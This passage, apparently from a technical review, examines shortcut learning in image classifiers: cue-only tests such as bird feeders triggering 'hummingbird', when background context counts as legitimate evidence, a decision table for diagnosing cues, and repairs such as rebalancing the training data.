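### Whether the cue alone triggers a class

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that can trigger a class by themselves. They split each class's logit into contributions from different patterns in the network's last internal layer. For each of the patterns that looked most likely to trigger the class, they altered a plain grey image to strengthen the pattern. A person then compared this image with the five training photos in which the pattern was strongest and their heat maps. If the images consistently showed something other than the object,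 the person marked the pattern as harmful.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes. One of these features was the bird feeder, which appears in 15% of the hummingbird training photos. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photos of feeders without hummingbirds, and four networks labelled them "hummingbird".

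Relying on a cue can harm a classifier in at least two ways. A network that associates feeders with hummingbirds may label a picture of a feeder "hummingbird" even when it contains no bird, and a normal test set may never reveal this error. The second kind of harm occurs when two classes share a cue. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training data, so the network mislabels many fountains as fireboats, which lowers its test accuracy.

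To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photos for each that showed the feature but not the object. They measured how often a network gave the object's class a higher probability for a photo of the object than for a photo of the feature alone. A network that didn't use the features should score close to 1. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850, so it gave the higher probability to the photo without the object in about 15% of the comparisons. A version first trained on a larger collection, in which some of the features have their own classes, scored 0.917.

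Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photos that at least two of four networks had mislabelled, so the scores are useful for comparing networks but not for estimating how often an ordinary photo of a bird feeder would cause an error.

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same definition of harm but a different test. They generated pictures of four dog breeds, put most of each breed's training pictures on one background, and tested each breed on a background that had accompanied another breed. An ordinary ResNet-18 got between 66% and 72% right on the three versions of this test. A network that labels an empty desert "bulldog" could still pass, because a visible Labrador might outweigh the desert. To find out whether the background alone triggers a class, one has to test the network on pictures of the background without a dog.

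### Where the standards disagree

The bird feeder is harmful by the standard of Neuhaus and colleagues. But if someone uses the network only to sort photos that already contain a bird, and hummingbirds are the only birds that visit the feeders, the feeder causes no errors and may help with blurred photos. It is unclear whether the feeder is harmful by the standard of Murali and colleagues. Most of the training photos of hummingbirds don't show a feeder, so breaking the link between feeders and hummingbirds might hardly change how difficult the task is.

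The leash from the first section has the opposite pattern. It isn't correlated with any class, so it doesn't make training easier, and a leash on its own doesn't lead the classifier to predict any class. It is harmless by both standards, but it causes errors when it covers an animal's face.

A weak shortcut can improve accuracy even when the cue no longer correlates with the class. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained small networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. They positioned a chosen share of the training shapes by class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, and the rest at random. In the test images, position was unrelated to class.

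When O'Mahony and colleagues placed between 10% and 50% of the shapes by class, the networks did better on the test than a network trained without bias. At 90%, accuracy was close to chance. They conjecture that a weak, easy pattern may help training reach a better solution. The result comes from one network design and very simple pictures. It also concerns average accuracy, which could rise even if the networks got worse at recognising squares on the right.

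Position is probably easier to learn than shape. If so, even the weak bias would be harmful under a literal reading of Murali and colleagues' definition, although it raised accuracy on the fair test. O'Mahony and colleagues call a bias harmful only if it is strong enough to overpower the shape.

Accuracy in use is the best of the three standards for a decision about a finished classifier, provided that someone knows the conditions of use and checks the groups separately. Murali and colleagues give an example with chest X-rays and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a drain. Their network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and 74% if not. The patients without a drain are the ones who may still need a diagnosis, so a high average would hide the failure that matters most. The drain may not explain the whole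 gap, since the disease could also be more visible in one group.

If nobody knows where the classifier will be used, the cue-only test is a sensible way to check for errors that could occur on pictures missing from the test set. Training difficulty is more useful earlier, when someone is still choosing the data and has no finished network to test.

### When context is legitimate evidence

A network that uses the background to recognise an object isn't necessarily defective. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious, because context helps when the object is small, hidden or ambiguous. Neuhaus et al. and Lynch et al. both acknowledge that people use context too.

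Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how much context helps 35 models. Removing the natural background from ImageNet photos lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When an image editor painted over the object and left only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Each of those answers is a false alarm by the cue-only standard, but the same information would have been useful if the object had been there but hard to see.

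Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto other backgrounds and ranked the pairs by how different the object was from the background's original class, as measured using the models. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the most different. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew, and they don't know why.

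The same background can also help one model and hinder another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in complete scenes and 71% with the background removed, while InternVL recognised more with the background present.

Janouskova and colleagues compared full photos with crops around the object that a separate program had detected. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, including with a simple centre crop.

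| Test photos | Complete photo | Crop around the object | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.23% | 82.89% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33% | 76.40% | 81.33% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 29.99% | 13.77% |
| ObjectNet | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.53% |

The first two collections have backgrounds like those in training, and the last two include unusual or misleading ones. Cropping around the object helped only on the last two, which fits the claim that context is useful until it changes. But on ObjectNet, the centre crop achieved most of the gain, so much of the benefit may come from enlarging the object. The loss on Hard ImageNet is also ambiguous, because Janouskova and colleagues found that the program often picked the wrong region in those images.

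The case for using context is stronger with mushrooms, since many species grow only in particular surroundings. Cropping images to the mushroom lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for recognising species, from 18.58% to 13.64%, although poor crops may again explain part of the loss.

The reply is that context is legitimate evidence only as long as the correlation holds in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which isn't about images, states this condition precisely. Let $z_c$ be the core feature, $z_s$ the suspect cue and $y$ the label. The cue is spurious if

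$$z_s\not\perp y\mid z_c\ \text{ in training},\qquad z_s\perp y\mid z_c\ \text{ in use}.$$

In words, the cue adds information about the label in training, beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none when the classifier is in use. The forest floor around a mushroom meets the first condition. It meets the second if people photograph their mushrooms on a kitchen table, but not if they photograph them where the mushrooms grow.

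The correlation between a cue and a label can last even if the cue doesn't cause the label. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing one wouldn't affect the other, but either could help predict the other as long as the moon exists.

Even if the correlation lasts, using the cue can harm some groups. With the invented figures from the section on comparing groups, if 80% of the marked photos show dogs, the network does better on average with the marker than without it, but it still mislabels 60% of the marked cats. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of mislabelling a cat.

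### A decision table

The table combines the tests from the earlier sections. "Better" and "worse" describe how well the network recognises the right class. The entries follow from the definitions and worked examples, not from an experiment that ran all five tests on the same networks. They assume clean edits and enough images.

| Role of the cue | Remove it: aligned images | Remove it: conflicting images | Insert it | Show it alone | Change its internal states | Action |
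|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused cue | No change | No change | No change | No class gains | No change | Leave it, and retest after any retraining |
| Class-neutral distractor | Better | Better | Classes become harder to tell apart | No class gains consistently | Better for every class | Crop it out, or train with it on all classes |
| Shortcut | Worse | Better | Output moves toward the cue's class | Output moves toward the cue's class | Output moves away from the cue's class | Break the correlation in the training data |
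| Shortcut seen only on conflicting images | Labels stay the same | Better | Labels change only on other classes | Output may move toward the cue's class | Fewer errors on conflicting images | Repair as for a shortcut, and report each group separately |
| Suppressor | Worse | Worse | Output changes, unless the rest of the scene changes to match | Output may favour a class | Output changes | Keep it, and test where the correction could fail |
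| Successful avoidance | No change | No change | No change | No class gains | Output changes if the network corrects for the cue | Keep it, and test faded or altered versions |

If a distractor or suppressor never accompanied a particular class in training, the two removal columns stand for any two classes. A network that avoids a cue by ignoring it gives the same results as one with an unused cue.

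A shortcut may be detectable from predicted labels only on images where the cue conflicts with the true class. When the cue and the class agree, the image may be so easy to classify that altering the cue doesn't change the predicted label, though it may still change the logits.

The internal test has to change the states that carry the cue, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the cue, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) also found. If changing one layer has no effect, the network may still use the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning involves the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the cue and late layers mostly losing the core features.

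Some patterns leave the matter undecided:

- **Removal helps both groups, but insertion favours one class.** The cue is probably both clutter and a shortcut, as the carton watermark seems to be. The directional push and the loss of separation show how much each contributes.
- **Removal hurts both groups.** The cue may be a suppressor, but the filler may also be doing the damage, or the network may have become used to seeing the cue beside every object. A sham edit tests the filler.
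- **The cue triggers a class alone but changes nothing in complete pictures.** This matters only if pictures without the object will occur in use.
- **Removal has an effect and insertion has none.** The pasted cue may look wrong to the network, or the effect of removal may come from the edit.
- **Two networks trained in the same way give different answers.** This probably happened with the patch in the Dominoes experiment. Each network then needs its own diagnosis, and a result from one doesn't carry over to the next version.

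### Choosing the repair

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Murali and colleagues trained a network on photos in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. It got 59.9% right when the backgrounds were reversed, compared with 80.2% when the training data had equal numbers of each combination of animal and background. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several repairs on medical images and also found rebalancing among the best.

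Rebalancing requires knowing which training images contain the cue and having enough images in which the cue conflicts with the label. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods when such images were very scarce. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, and the only one that didn't need the images sorted into groups. It adds edited images to the training data to break the correlation between cue and label. A repair can also be temporary. According to *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), further training on data with a strong shortcut can quickly undo the benefit of earlier training without one.

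If retraining isn't possible, one can subtract the cue's contribution from the logit. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for the features they had found, removing only contributions that raised the class's logit. The score of the network they had used to find the features rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The vision transformer's score rose only from 0.850 to 0.859, with no change in accuracy.

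None of this helps much with a class-neutral distractor, because it isn't correlated with any class and doesn't push predictions towards one. It can still do serious damage, as the coloured patches did to the skin-lesion network retrained on images without them. Removing a cue from all the training images can therefore replace a shortcut with a distractor. If the red marker will keep appearing once the classifier is in use, it is better to put it on dogs and cats equally often in training, so that the network learns to recognise both with the marker present.
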